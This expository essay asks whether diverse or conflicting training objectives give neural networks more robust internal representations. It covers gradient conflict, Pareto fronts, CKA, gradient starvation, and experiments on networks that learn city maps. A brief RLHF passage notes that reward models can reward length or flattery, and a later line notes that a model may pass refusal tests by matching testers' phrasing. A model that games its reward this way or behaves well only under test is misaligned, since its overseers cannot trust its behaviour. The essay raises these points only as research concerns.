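# Do diverse and partly conflicting training objectives produce more robust internal representations?

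## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step so that the network gets better at a stated goal, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. Many networks serve more than one goal. A driving system has to find the edges of the road and judge how far away things are, and a chatbot has to be useful and turn down dangerous requests. Training one network on several tasks, with shared internal layers, is called multitask learning. Its appeal since the 1990s has been that learning one task might help the network learn the others.

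A bolder idea is that conflicting goals help too. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue this for measures of fairness, privacy and accuracy that, in theory, no model can fully satisfy at once. They contend that training on contradictory measures together keeps a model from fitting any one of them too closely and makes it more reliable under real-world conditions. If they are right, the network should develop internal features that serve many purposes and still work when the setting changes. That would matter for AI safety, because developers want a chatbot's good conduct to extend to situations nobody thought of during training.

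### A network that learns a map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a small world in which all the parts of this question are easy to see. Park took the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, gave each city a code such as c_0865, and generated questions about how far apart two cities are, what angle three of them form, and whether the line joining one pair crosses the line joining another. The network receives the codes and answers but never the coordinates.

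The objective here is a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's predictions miss the true answers. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training adjusts the weights by a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, then computes the gradient again, and repeats this many thousands of times. When a question enters the network, each layer turns it into a new set of numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes a city is the network's representation of that city. A feature is a property, such as longitude, that the representation encodes and that later layers can use.

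The loss has no term for longitude, and a network could lower it without representing longitude. If Park had assigned the codes from west to east, the network could have estimated a city's rough longitude from its code, but would have failed on the first new city with an arbitrary code. A feature that predicts the right answer in training but fails elsewhere is called a shortcut.

Chatbots need a different kind of objective, since no formula gives the right answer to most requests. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each answer a score r. Its loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ is an increasing function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the loss falls as the preferred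 answer's score rises relative to the other's. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Developers can create several objectives by collecting separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. This method can also reward shortcuts, since length and flattery will raise the score if raters happened to prefer long or flattering answers.

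### Three changes that look alike

Someone could add variety to the city network's training by asking the same distance question about more cities, which gives one objective more varied data. They could also add questions about angles and areas. These objectives are compatible, because every answer follows from the same map and a single network could get them all right. (Park's network trained on all seven kinds of question did learn them all.) Or they could label some examples of a distance query with the straight-line distance and other examples of the same query with the distance by road. No single answer matches both labels, so beyond some point the network can improve on one set only by getting worse on the other. This is a trade-off, which Dai and Xiao define formally as a case where capping one measure, such as the loss of privacy, lowers the best value that any model can reach on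 another, such as accuracy.

Much of the literature treats these changes as one. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, count each training example and each task as one more constraint on the network. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, point out that recognising one cat can amount to several tasks if some photographs show only its eyes behind a plant and others only its paws. Combining the changes may not harm a theory of why constraints help, but it makes experiments hard to interpret, because a new task usually comes with new data and either could explain an improvement. Adding more labels to the same inputs avoids this problem. CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 pictures of faces, labels each picture with 40 yes-or-no attributes, so going from one attribute to forty adds objectives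 without adding pictures.

Dai and Xiao consider the objection that the benefit comes from the diversity of measures rather than their inconsistency. They concede that plurality does not logically require inconsistency, but reply that in practice a large set of measures will almost inevitably contain some. This is a reason to tolerate conflict, but it is not evidence that conflict itself adds anything.

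### Gradient conflict and trade-offs

Researchers often detect "conflict" by comparing gradients. With g₁ and g₂ as the gradients of two objectives, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos φ = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖),

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and ‖g‖ is the length of g. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call the gradients conflicting when the cosine is below zero, which means that they point more than 90 degrees apart. The sign matters because a small step of size α that follows objective 1 alone changes the loss of objective 2 by about −α(g₁ · g₂), as *Recon* (2023) sets out. If the product is negative, progress on one loss raises the other.

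Compatible objectives can meet this definition. Take a network with just two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the losses

L₁ = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² and L₂ = (2w₁ − w₂ − 0.5)².

Both losses are zero at (0.5, 0.5). At (0, 1.2), their gradients are (0.4, 0.4) and (−6.8, 3.4), with a cosine of about −0.32. A step of size 0.01 from there on L₂ alone cuts L₂ from 2.89 to 2.34 but raises L₁ from 0.040 to 0.055. Yet ordinary training on L₁ + L₂ from the same point, with small enough steps, still ends at (0.5, 0.5). The gradients conflict in about two fifths of all directions from that solution, and in the others their cosine is +0.32. *Dual Optimal* (2026), on shaping a language model's persona, likewise assumes in its theory that all the constraints have a joint solution, that the gradients conflict on the way there, and that the conflict is a local condition at one training step. Yu and colleagues also hold that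 conflict does damage only when combined with very unequal gradients and sharp curvature, and they try to prevent that damage by altering the conflicting gradients.

If L₃ = (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² replaces L₂, no setting minimises both losses, because L₁ is lowest when the weights add up to 1 and L₃ when they add up to 2. Every total from 1 to 2 is Pareto optimal, meaning that neither loss can be lowered without raising the other. These solutions form the Pareto front. The common way to pick a point on it is scalarisation, which combines the losses into one number, usually a weighted sum. Minimising aL₁ + (1 − a)L₃ gives a total of 2 − a. With a = 0.5, each loss is 0.25; with a = 0.9, L₁ is 0.01 and L₃ is 0.81.

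On the front between totals of 1 and 2, the gradients of L₁ and L₃ point in exactly opposite directions. At a total of 3, their cosine is +1, and training lowers both losses for a while even though the trade-off is real. The two cases differ in where training can end. In *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026), the condition for a point where no small step lowers one loss without raising the other is that some weighted average of the two gradients is zero. At such a point, either at least one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions.

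Three qualifications apply to real networks. First, minimizing a weighted sum of losses can miss good compromises. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, explain that when all losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, each point on the front can be reached by some weighting of the losses. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that this fails in general, even for two-layer linear networks. Second, some trade-offs come from a shortage of capacity. According to *Small Towers Make Big Differences* (2020), a large enough network with some parts reserved for each task can bring the training loss to zero on all of them. However, no network, however large, could fit two different labels for an identical query. Third, a trade-off in training may not appear in use. When Xin and colleagues trained models to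 translate English into French and Romanian, the training losses traced a clear front, but on test sentences a single mixture of the two languages was best for both.

A negative cosine is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off. Elich and colleagues found that gradients from different images within one task can conflict as much as gradients from different tasks, and sometimes more. If two tasks use different inputs, their cosine partly reflects the inputs, as *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows for predictions about molecules. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflict is rare in large-scale language-model training. Conflict is also a poor predictor of interference, which occurs when training on one objective worsens another. *ForkMerge* (2023) found no strong correlation between the two. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict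 the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that no directional measure of conflict during training reliably predicted the final trade-off across 63 controlled configurations.

### What "robust" can mean

Studies of this question use at least five meanings of the word.

| Meaning | Usual measurement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to a new task | A linear probe, or fine-tuning on the new task | Reading coordinates off a network that learned only distances |
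| Accuracy out of distribution | Accuracy on inputs that differ in kind from the training data | Pairs of continents that never met in a training question |
| Resistance to altered inputs | Accuracy under the most damaging change within a set limit | A photograph with pixel changes too small to notice |
| Similarity across separately trained networks | CKA | Two networks with different random starting weights |
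| Stability under further training | Change in activations, or in accuracy on the old task | The city map before and after new cities join it |

A linear probe is a simple linear model that learns to predict some property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed, whereas fine-tuning continues to train the network on the new task. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced probes as a way to see problems that the loss and error rate can hide. However, probes can miss differences between representations. Park could recover city coordinates from most of the networks that had learned a single kind of question, yet their representations differed substantially in directions the probe did not use.

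CKA, or centred kernel alignment, deals with the fact that a given neuron in one network has no counterpart in another. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, feed the same inputs to both networks, work out for each network how alike its activations are for every pair of inputs, and compare the two resulting tables. If X and Y hold the activations, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero, then

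CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation and uniform rescaling. It also has a serious bias. With 200 inputs and 8,192 activations per input, unrelated representations can score 0.976, and a corrected version of the formula brings that down to 0.001, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026). Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider networks score higher by chance, and that deeper ones do too when researchers report the best match among many layers. Raw CKA scores from networks of different sizes are hard to trust.

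A network can be robust in one of these senses but not in another. Two networks that rely on the same shortcut will have similar representations and will both fail out of distribution. A network that ignores every detail an attacker could change also loses details that help on ordinary images. Activations that barely change during further training protect old skills but may slow the learning of new ones. Park's networks trained on several kinds of question resembled one another more closely than those trained on a single kind, yet the network trained on all seven still incorporated new cities poorly when its fine-tuning included certain kinds of question. Fine-tuning can also reduce similarity. Huh and colleagues report that CLIP, an image network trained to match pictures with captions, became less aligned with language models after fine-tuning on image classification.

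### What a fair comparison holds equal

Before attributing an improvement to extra objectives, researchers have to rule out more ordinary causes. Data is the hardest to equalise. If the total number of examples stays fixed, adding a second task halves the number for the first, but if each task keeps its full set, the multitask network sees twice as many. Careful researchers report which option they chose, or add labels to the same inputs. Compute is also hard to equalise. Xin and colleagues gave every method the same batch size and number of steps, but methods that needed a separate gradient for each task ran at about 5 steps a second instead of 12. Network size matters too, because their larger networks did better on two translation tasks at once.

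Tuning deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. When Xin and colleagues simulated a search over only three learning rates (the size of each training step), the results varied 6 to 7 times as much with which three they happened to try as with the random seed. A small gain over a poorly tuned single-task network is therefore weak evidence that the added objectives helped, even if the gain repeats across seeds.

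The networks being compared should also perform equally well on the original task, since a network that learned that task better may transfer better for that reason alone. Park's single-task networks reached accuracy comparable to the others, so accuracy cannot explain the difference in similarity. An experiment that isolates the effect of conflict would need two sets of objectives alike in number, data and difficulty, with only one set involving a trade-off between objectives.

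Two networks can behave identically but have very different internal representations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that turn a pixel's position into its colour and draw the same picture of a skull. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website for breeding images by picking favourites, had evolved one of them with no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained the other by ordinary gradient descent to copy the picture. The picture shows the output for every possible input, so no test of behaviour could tell the networks apart, but changing single weights revealed a difference. In the evolved network, selected weights controlled recognisable things such as the height of the mouth, while in the trained network such changes produced meaningless distortions. The networks' origins differed in several ways besides the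 presence of a fixed objective, so the comparison doesn't show what made the evolved one tidier. Behaviour reveals even less about a chatbot's representations, because tests cover only a small fraction of its possible inputs. A model that refuses every harmful request in testing may have a feature for harm, or only one for the way testers phrase their requests.

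## Why might more tasks lead a network to more general features?

There are four main arguments that extra tasks would push a network towards general features. The extra tasks might rule out most other solutions, force the network to encode the hidden variables that all the answers depend on, supply more data for the shared layers, or stop an easy shortcut from being enough.

### Fewer solutions

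Any network that solves two tasks also solves each one separately, so adding a task can never enlarge the set of solutions. In the two-weight example, L₁ is zero along one line of weight settings and L₂ is zero along another. The lines cross only at (0.5, 0.5), so adding the second loss reduces infinitely many solutions to one.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, use this kind of reasoning to explain why artificial networks resemble brains. They picture all possible settings of a network as a landscape whose height is performance on a task. If there is a single peak, every system that does the task well must share certain features, but if there are many distant peaks, each system's features are mostly an accident of its history. Their contravariance principle is that harder goals have fewer solutions, so two systems that meet a hard goal are likely to be alike.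 As evidence, they cite networks trained only to recognise objects. The hidden layers of these networks predict neural activity in the primate visual system at least as well as models fitted directly to neural recordings.

Huh and colleagues extend the principle to the number of tasks. Their multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations work well for N tasks than for any smaller number, so networks should grow more alike as they learn to do more. They compared 78 image networks with different designs, objectives and training data, and found that those that did well on a broad set of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. But this is a correlation with competence, and the stronger networks may have differed from the weaker ones in many ways besides the number of training tasks. Park's city-map networks, which became more similar when trained on more kinds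 of question, are a more direct test.

The extent of the convergence is also unclear. Huh and colleagues listed each input's nearest neighbours according to two networks and computed the share that appeared in both lists. Between image and language models, this share rose with ability, but only to 0.16 out of a possible 1. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that this is a weak criterion, since two networks can give an input the same nearest neighbours even if the distances between inputs differ. Gröger and colleagues had corrected the scores for chance and found that the upward trend remained for neighbours but largely disappeared for CKA. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction itself can remove the trend, because it was applied to the best score among many pairs of layers. In one family of language models, it changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85. When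 they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign, and they conclude that whether networks converge globally is still an open question.

Even complete convergence would not show that the shared features are good ones. Huh and colleagues argue that the smaller set of solutions also generalises better because, with more training examples, performance on the training set becomes a better guide to performance in the world. That reason concerns the amount of data, so it does not show that each added task would also improve generalisation. Suppose a network has to classify digits printed in coloured ink. Some solutions use the colour, and others use only the shape. Adding a second task, naming the ink colour, rules out every network that ignores colour. Fewer solutions remain, and all of them encode a feature that could mislead the digit classifier.

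### A formal version, and what it assumes

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems about two networks that solve the same task. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in the simplest case, outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). Two layers, one from each network, are weakly aligned if multiplying one layer's sums by a matrix and adding a constant gives the other's. They are strongly aligned if their neurons can be paired one-to-one so that each is a rescaled copy of its partner.

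A neuron counts as used if the task's inputs push its sum to both sides of zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. The hardness of the task at layer ℓ is m_ℓ(ε), the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of the given design can bring the loss down to ε. If the layer has d_ℓ neurons, and the two networks are weakly aligned both there and at the next layer, then

share of neurons with an exact partner ≥ m_ℓ(ε) / d_ℓ.

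If a task needs at least 80 neurons in a layer of 100, at least 80% of the layer's neurons must match neurons in the other network. Each neuron in use puts a kink in the next layer's activations where the weighted sum of its inputs crosses zero. A matrix can rotate or stretch the activations but cannot smooth out a kink, so the other network must have a neuron that switches on or off at the same point.

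This result assumes weak alignment. A second theorem, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, assumes weak alignment only at the last layer and shows, working backwards, that the neurons of each earlier layer must match too. It requires every layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no neuron is redundant. It allows exceptions, but they occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

The theorems concern one hard task, so applying them to many tasks requires a further argument. A network that solves two tasks also solves the first, so adding a task cannot lower m_ℓ. But it raises m_ℓ only if the new task needs neurons that the old one did not, so thirty tasks that a network can solve with the same few neurons are no harder by this measure than one.

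The argument is weakest in assuming that networks are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi leave open for future work whether real networks are minimal and whether training tends to produce the exceptions. They argue that tasks probably require a good share of a layer's neurons, because larger language models keep reaching a lower loss, which suggests that the added neurons are useful. This evidence is indirect, and it bears more on how many neurons a task needs than on how many redundant neurons a trained network has.

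The two networks that draw the same skull show how far ordinary training can end up from a minimal solution. By the count of Kumar and colleagues, the evolved network builds its picture from 24 distinct internal patterns, while the trained one contains far more than it needs. (They are not a counterexample to the theorems, as most of their neurons use other functions, such as sines.)

### Good outputs, fractured features

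Kumar and colleagues see the trained skull as an example of a general problem, which they call a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each for a different context. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other, such as when changing the hair colour in a generated image also changes the foliage behind it. They compare this kind of representation to spaghetti code, in which copies of the same logic are scattered across many files.

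In the skull image, the concept is symmetry. The evolved network's ancestors produced symmetric images long before they produced anything like a skull, and the later network reuses the same machinery for both sides of the face. The trained network was optimized directly to produce the skull, and the two halves of its image become symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers.

A little evidence suggests that language models have the same problem. In three out of three trials, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers. But with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 all three times. GPT-4 gets both right. It may have acquired a single mechanism for adding, or it may just have separate mechanisms for more kinds of object, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. Kumar and colleagues also cite research on a network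 trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network kept track of the state of the board, but it did so through many rules that each applied to a few particular positions.

This is a serious problem for the argument from fewer solutions. Both orderly and fractured networks can solve a task, and adding tasks reduces the number of possible networks without necessarily removing the fractured ones first. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two different skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether symmetry becomes a single shared feature. This experiment would help settle the matter, but they have not run it. They think the features could unify, but that the network could also reach a lower loss while becoming even more fractured.

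They also suspect that learning everything at once does harm. A language model is trained on calculus and arithmetic at the same time. Calculus needs arithmetic, but the model's arithmetic is not yet good enough to build on, so the model may develop separate arithmetic tricks just for calculus. If so, the order of the tasks matters as well as their number.

### Tasks that span the hidden variables

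In some settings, training on many tasks at once provably does lead to an orderly representation. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, consider inputs that come from a hidden point x with D coordinates. The network never receives x itself. At each time step it gets a new measurement of x, with random noise of size σ, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. It then has to answer N yes-or-no questions, each of which asks on which side of a straight boundary x lies:

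is cᵢ · x > bᵢ ?

Here cᵢ is a unit vector perpendicular to boundary i, and bᵢ sets the boundary's distance from the origin. With two coordinates, the boundaries are lines in a plane.

The theorem has three conditions on the problem. There must be at least as many questions as coordinates (N ≥ D), the directions cᵢ must between them span all D dimensions, and σ must be above zero. In matrix terms, the second condition is that C, the matrix with one cᵢ in each row, has full rank. The network must also answer optimally, so that each output pᵢ is the correct probability of a "yes" given all the measurements so far. Then its internal state must contain μ, the best estimate of the hidden point, and the outputs are enough to recover it:

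μ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ [ (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(p) + b ],

where t is the number of measurements and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

In an example with two coordinates, the boundaries are the two axes, so C is the identity matrix and both offsets are zero. The noise scale σ/√t is 0.1, and the network outputs 0.84 for "is x₁ above zero?" and 0.023 for "is x₂ above zero?". These probabilities correspond to about 1 and about −2 standard deviations, respectively. Multiplying by 0.1 gives the point (0.1, −0.2).

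If the second boundary is instead the line x₁ = 0.2, which is parallel to the first, the same point produces outputs of 0.84 and 0.16, but so does every other point with x₁ = 0.1. The matrix CᵀC no longer has an inverse, and x₂ can't be recovered from the outputs, even if more vertical lines are added. The network might still encode x₂, but its tasks don't require it to.

Noise matters because it makes the network less confident about points near a boundary, so its confidence indicates a point's distance from that boundary. Without noise, the two outputs in the first case would be exactly 1 and 0, which would only place the point somewhere in the lower right quadrant.

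Part of the theorem follows almost immediately, because the network computes its outputs from its internal state, so any information in the outputs must also be in that state. It is less obvious that a linear probe can recover this information, at least approximately. It can because the function that usually turns a network's final sums into probabilities has nearly the same shape as Φ, so Φ⁻¹ almost cancels it. With many more random boundaries than coordinates, the directions that encode the coordinates are also at right angles to one another.

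Vafidis and colleagues tested this first on recurrent networks, which update an internal state as each measurement arrives. They froze a trained network, fitted a linear probe on points from three quadrants of the plane and tested the probe on the fourth. The median r² (the share of variation that the probe explains) was 0.96 over five networks, compared with 0.97 when the probe was fitted on points from all four quadrants. They call this out-of-distribution generalisation, though the network had trained on all four quadrants and only the probe was fitted without the fourth. The test therefore shows that the network's map of the plane is regular, but not how the network would perform in regions it had not trained on.

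Varying the number of tasks gave results close to the theory. With two hidden coordinates, small GPT-2-style transformers did very well with as few as two tasks, while recurrent networks kept improving as tasks were added. With more coordinates, results were poor when there were fewer tasks than coordinates. Once there were as many tasks as coordinates, the transformers were almost perfect. The recurrent networks also improved, but more gradually when there were many coordinates.

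All the questions are about the same inputs, so this is a fairly clean demonstration of what extra objectives can do. But in this setting, more noise in the data could replace most of the tasks. Networks trained on 3 tasks with more noise did as well on the probe test as networks trained on 12, even though they answered fewer training questions correctly (a little over 90%).

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to ordinary networks. Nobody knows how many hidden variables there are behind photographs or text, or whether a given set of tasks spans them. None of the questions here requires solving another first, so the worry about calculus and arithmetic does not arise. Even if a linear probe works at the last layer, the representations in earlier layers may still be fractured.

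### Pooling data across tasks

Training on more tasks can also give a network more examples from which to learn shared features. Suppose the right answer to task j is fⱼ(h(x)), where h computes features common to all the tasks and fⱼ is a simple function specific to that task. Then every example from every task provides some information about h. Once a network has learned h, it needs to learn only a simple function for a new task, and a few examples may be enough.

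Jonathan Baxter gave the first general guarantees of this kind in 2000. In 2016, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes bounded the error on a new task by one term that shrinks as 1/√t and another that shrinks as 1/√m, where t is the number of training tasks and m is the number of examples of the new task. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, note that this bound leaves out the number of examples per training task. It is therefore the same for ten tasks with a million examples each as for ten with a thousand, which does not fit the success of networks pretrained on a few very large tasks.

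Their own bound, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

excess error ≤ (1/ν) √[ (C(H) + t·C(F)) / (n·t) ] + √[ C(F) / m ].

The excess error is how much worse the network does on the new task than the true h and f would. C(H) measures the complexity of the set of functions from which the learner chooses h, and C(F) does the same for the task-specific functions. Each training task has n examples, so n·t is the total amount of training data. The first term is the error from having learned h imperfectly, and the second is the error from learning the new task's own function from m examples. Learning the new task from scratch would give an error term of roughly √[(C(H) + C(F)) / m], which is much larger if h is complicated and m is small.

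The number ν measures task diversity. Let h′ be some rival to the true features h. For each training task, find the best task-specific function to put on top of h′ and see how much higher the loss is than with the true features. Call the average over the training tasks d_train(h′), and call the same quantity for the least favourable new task d_new(h′). The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if every rival satisfies

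d_new(h′) ≤ d_train(h′)/ν + ε,

where ε is a small allowance for error. When ν is large, features that do nearly as well as the true ones in training will do nearly as well on any new task. When ν is close to zero, features can look fine in training and fail afterwards.

If each task's answer is a weighted sum of r shared features, the tasks are diverse when their weight vectors span all r dimensions. ν is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average of αⱼαⱼᵀ, where αⱼ is the weight vector of task j. This eigenvalue measures how well the vectors cover the direction they cover least. For two features and two tasks with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, it is 0.5. If the vectors are only 10 degrees apart, it is about 0.008, and the first term of the bound is about 66 times larger. If they are identical, it is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Vafidis and colleagues also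 need the weight vectors to span all the dimensions, but ν measures how well they do so.

An example with invented numbers shows how much of the benefit comes simply from having more data. If C(H) is 10,000, C(F) is 10, n is 1,000 and ν is fixed, the first square root is 3.2 with one task, 1.0 with ten and 0.33 with a hundred. But a hundred tasks also bring a hundred times as many examples as one. If the total stays at 100,000 examples, the square root rises from 0.32 with ten tasks to 0.33 with a hundred and 0.45 with a thousand, because each new task has its own function to learn. So with a fixed amount of data, more tasks improve the bound only if they increase ν.

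The bound also assumes that every task draws its inputs from the same distribution and that the true h and fⱼ are among the functions the learner considers. It therefore applies to new tasks only when their inputs come from that distribution.

### Why none of this favours conflict

The arguments from fewer solutions, hidden variables and pooled data all require compatible tasks. Where there is a real trade-off, as between L₁ and L₃ in the two-weight example, the tasks have no shared solutions. In the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues, one hidden point determines the right answer to every question. In the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues, one set of features supports the best possible predictor for every task. These results do not show that networks that compromise well between conflicting tasks are few or have better features.

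Cao and Yamins discuss one case with competing goals. Olshausen and Field trained a simple model of early vision to reproduce its input accurately while keeping its total activity low, and it developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. A trade-off can evidently produce useful features. But the benefit may have come from the specific constraint of low activity, so the example gives no reason to think that an arbitrary conflicting goal would have worked. Dai and Xiao's claim that conflict itself prevents overfitting needs separate support.

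### Making a shortcut insufficient

The remaining argument starts from a known problem with training on one objective, which is that gradient descent can stop learning useful features because an easier one has already reduced the loss. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation and showed that features present in most examples slow the learning of rarer ones.

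The cause is the shape of the usual classification loss. If s is the network's score in favour of the right answer, the loss on that example is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its slope has size 1/(1 + eˢ). The slope is 0.5 at a score of 0 and 0.0067 at a score of 5, about 75 times smaller. The slope depends only on the score, so once an easy feature has made the score high, the example barely changes the weights, and other features that would also have predicted the answer get almost no training signal.

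*Gradient Starvation* (2020) says that feature i starves feature j if making i stronger in the data lowers the trained network's response to j. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified network with two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. It also shows the effect in a network with 500 hidden neurons, trained on two classes of points that curve around each other on a plane. The network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. But when the points are shifted slightly, so that a narrow gap separates the classes along the horizontal axis, the network ignores the vertical coordinate. Longer training and several standard remedies made no difference.

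Relying on a misleading feature can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In one test, a network sorts handwritten digits into low and high, and colour predicts the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. A network trained on grey versions scored 73.0% on the test, close to the 75% maximum set by deliberate errors in the labels, so the digits' shapes were informative enough to do much better. In another test, a network that distinguished blond from dark hair in CelebA photos of faces was right 94.6% of the time overall but only 40.4% of the time for blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training data.

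A second objective could help by creating errors that the easy feature can't remove. *Gradient Starvation* borrows a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book by following the arrows. If it also had to predict the opponent's reply, which no arrow marks, its loss on that task would stay high while it relied on the arrows, and the gradient would keep pushing it to learn features of the position itself.

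This works only if the shortcut fails on the second task and the features that the second task requires are also useful for the first. Neither condition is guaranteed. For example, if the second task were labeling the CelebA faces as male or female, it would strengthen the feature that misleads the hair classifier.

Even with a well-chosen second task, the shared layers might learn to encode the chess position while the part of the network that picks the move keeps following the arrows, because the arrows still fit its training data perfectly. A linear probe would find the better features, and someone could retrain the last layer to use them. Until then, the network would still fail on a book without arrows.

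As an alternative to a second task, *Gradient Starvation* proposes a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. This stops the easy feature from raising the outputs without limit, which leaves some signal for the other features. The penalty raised accuracy on blond men from 40.4% to 83.2%, though overall accuracy fell by three points. It also raised accuracy on the recoloured digits from 23.7% to 68.4%, but the researchers tuned the penalty for that test on the test images. The network still learned the colours, but it learned the shapes as well. The penalty is in a sense a conflicting objective, since the original loss always falls as the outputs grow, but it helps because it acts on the specific cause of the starvation.

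Starvation of weaker features can protect a network from overfitting when the dominant feature is as reliable in use as in training. Whether adding a second objective improves on training with a single objective depends on how conditions will change after training, which the training data may not reveal.

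## What do controlled experiments on many-task training show?

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, showed early on that training on several tasks can produce what they call abstract representations, in which the network encodes each hidden variable in much the same way whatever the values of the others. They fitted a linear classifier to the activations from one part of the space of hidden variables and tested it on another part, much as Vafidis and colleagues did later. After the network had trained on several yes-or-no tasks, the classifier also worked on the second part. They got the same result when the network learned from rewards instead of correct answers. The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues later explained why an optimal network would behave like this.

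More recent experiments test two questions this leaves open: whether networks trained on different tasks end up with similar representations, and whether good representations make it easier to learn something new.

### Different questions, similar maps

Park's city networks answered up to seven kinds of question. Besides distances, angles and crossings, the questions covered the compass direction from one city to another, the area formed by three cities, the perimeter of a group, and whether a city lies inside the outline of a group. Every training run used 42 million questions, drawn from a pool of one million of each kind. A network trained on two kinds of question therefore got as much training as a network trained on one, but with twice as many distinct questions.

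Networks trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities in very different ways. Park plotted the activations along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Distance questions produced strands, angle questions a curved sheet, and compass questions separate clusters. CKA between networks trained on different kinds of question was as low as 0.48. Even two networks trained on the same kind could differ a good deal if they started from different random weights.

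When each network was trained on two kinds of question, every pair of networks had a CKA score above 0.84. The most informative pairs had no kind of question in common, for example one network trained on distances and areas and another on angles and compass directions. These pairs averaged about 0.85 in the later layers. Their average hardly rose with three kinds of question, although it was still rising in an earlier layer. The starting weights also mattered less, since networks trained on the same two kinds from different starting weights scored at least 0.89. Chance inflation, which can ruin CKA, is not a serious worry here because Park compared roughly 4,500 cities with 256 activations each, and unrelated activations would score only about 0.05 at that size.

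Park takes this as partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis and concludes that the diversity of tasks, not just the quantity of data, drives the convergence. The experiment doesn't fully separate diversity from quantity, since no network saw two million distinct questions of a single kind. But the single-kind networks were already accurate, and their representations had largely stopped changing after the first 15% of training, so more questions of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

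Crossing questions differed from the rest in that a network trained only on them never learned them. Its loss stayed high, its accuracy stayed near chance, and a linear probe found no coordinates. A network did learn crossing when those questions were paired with any other kind, even though it saw only half as many crossing questions. Park suggests that training on the easier task produces a map of the cities, which the network can then use for crossing. If so, the second task helped by getting training started rather than by ruling out bad solutions, since the network trained on crossing alone had not found any solution.

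The network trained on all seven kinds of task produced the clearest map. Its first two principal components looked like a map of the world, so no probe was needed to find the coordinates. Park does not know why training on more tasks would make the map so prominent.

### Adding cities to the map

A network that represents existing cities well can still be bad at adding new ones to that representation. Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic and fine-tuned the seven-task network on 100,000 questions of one kind that mentioned them, mixed with older questions so that it would retain what it had learned. If the network stores one position for each city and uses that position for every task, learning a new city from angle questions should also let it answer questions about area or direction. Training on angle questions did carry over substantially to all the other kinds, but training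 on distance questions carried over to none, leaving the network able to answer only distance questions about the new cities.

Park then tried all 21 pairs of question types. A pair should do roughly as well on each kind of question as the better of its two members does alone. The pairs that fell clearly short all included distance questions. Adding distance questions to the fine-tuning data could therefore undo part of the gain from the other questions.

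The same problem appeared in the activations. Park trained a linear probe to read coordinates from the activations for 4,000 of the original cities, then applied it to the new ones. The position errors were nearly ten times as large when fine-tuning included distance questions as when it did not. A network trained on the new cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors. The network's small size did not explain them either, because the pattern persisted in one with about four times as many weights.

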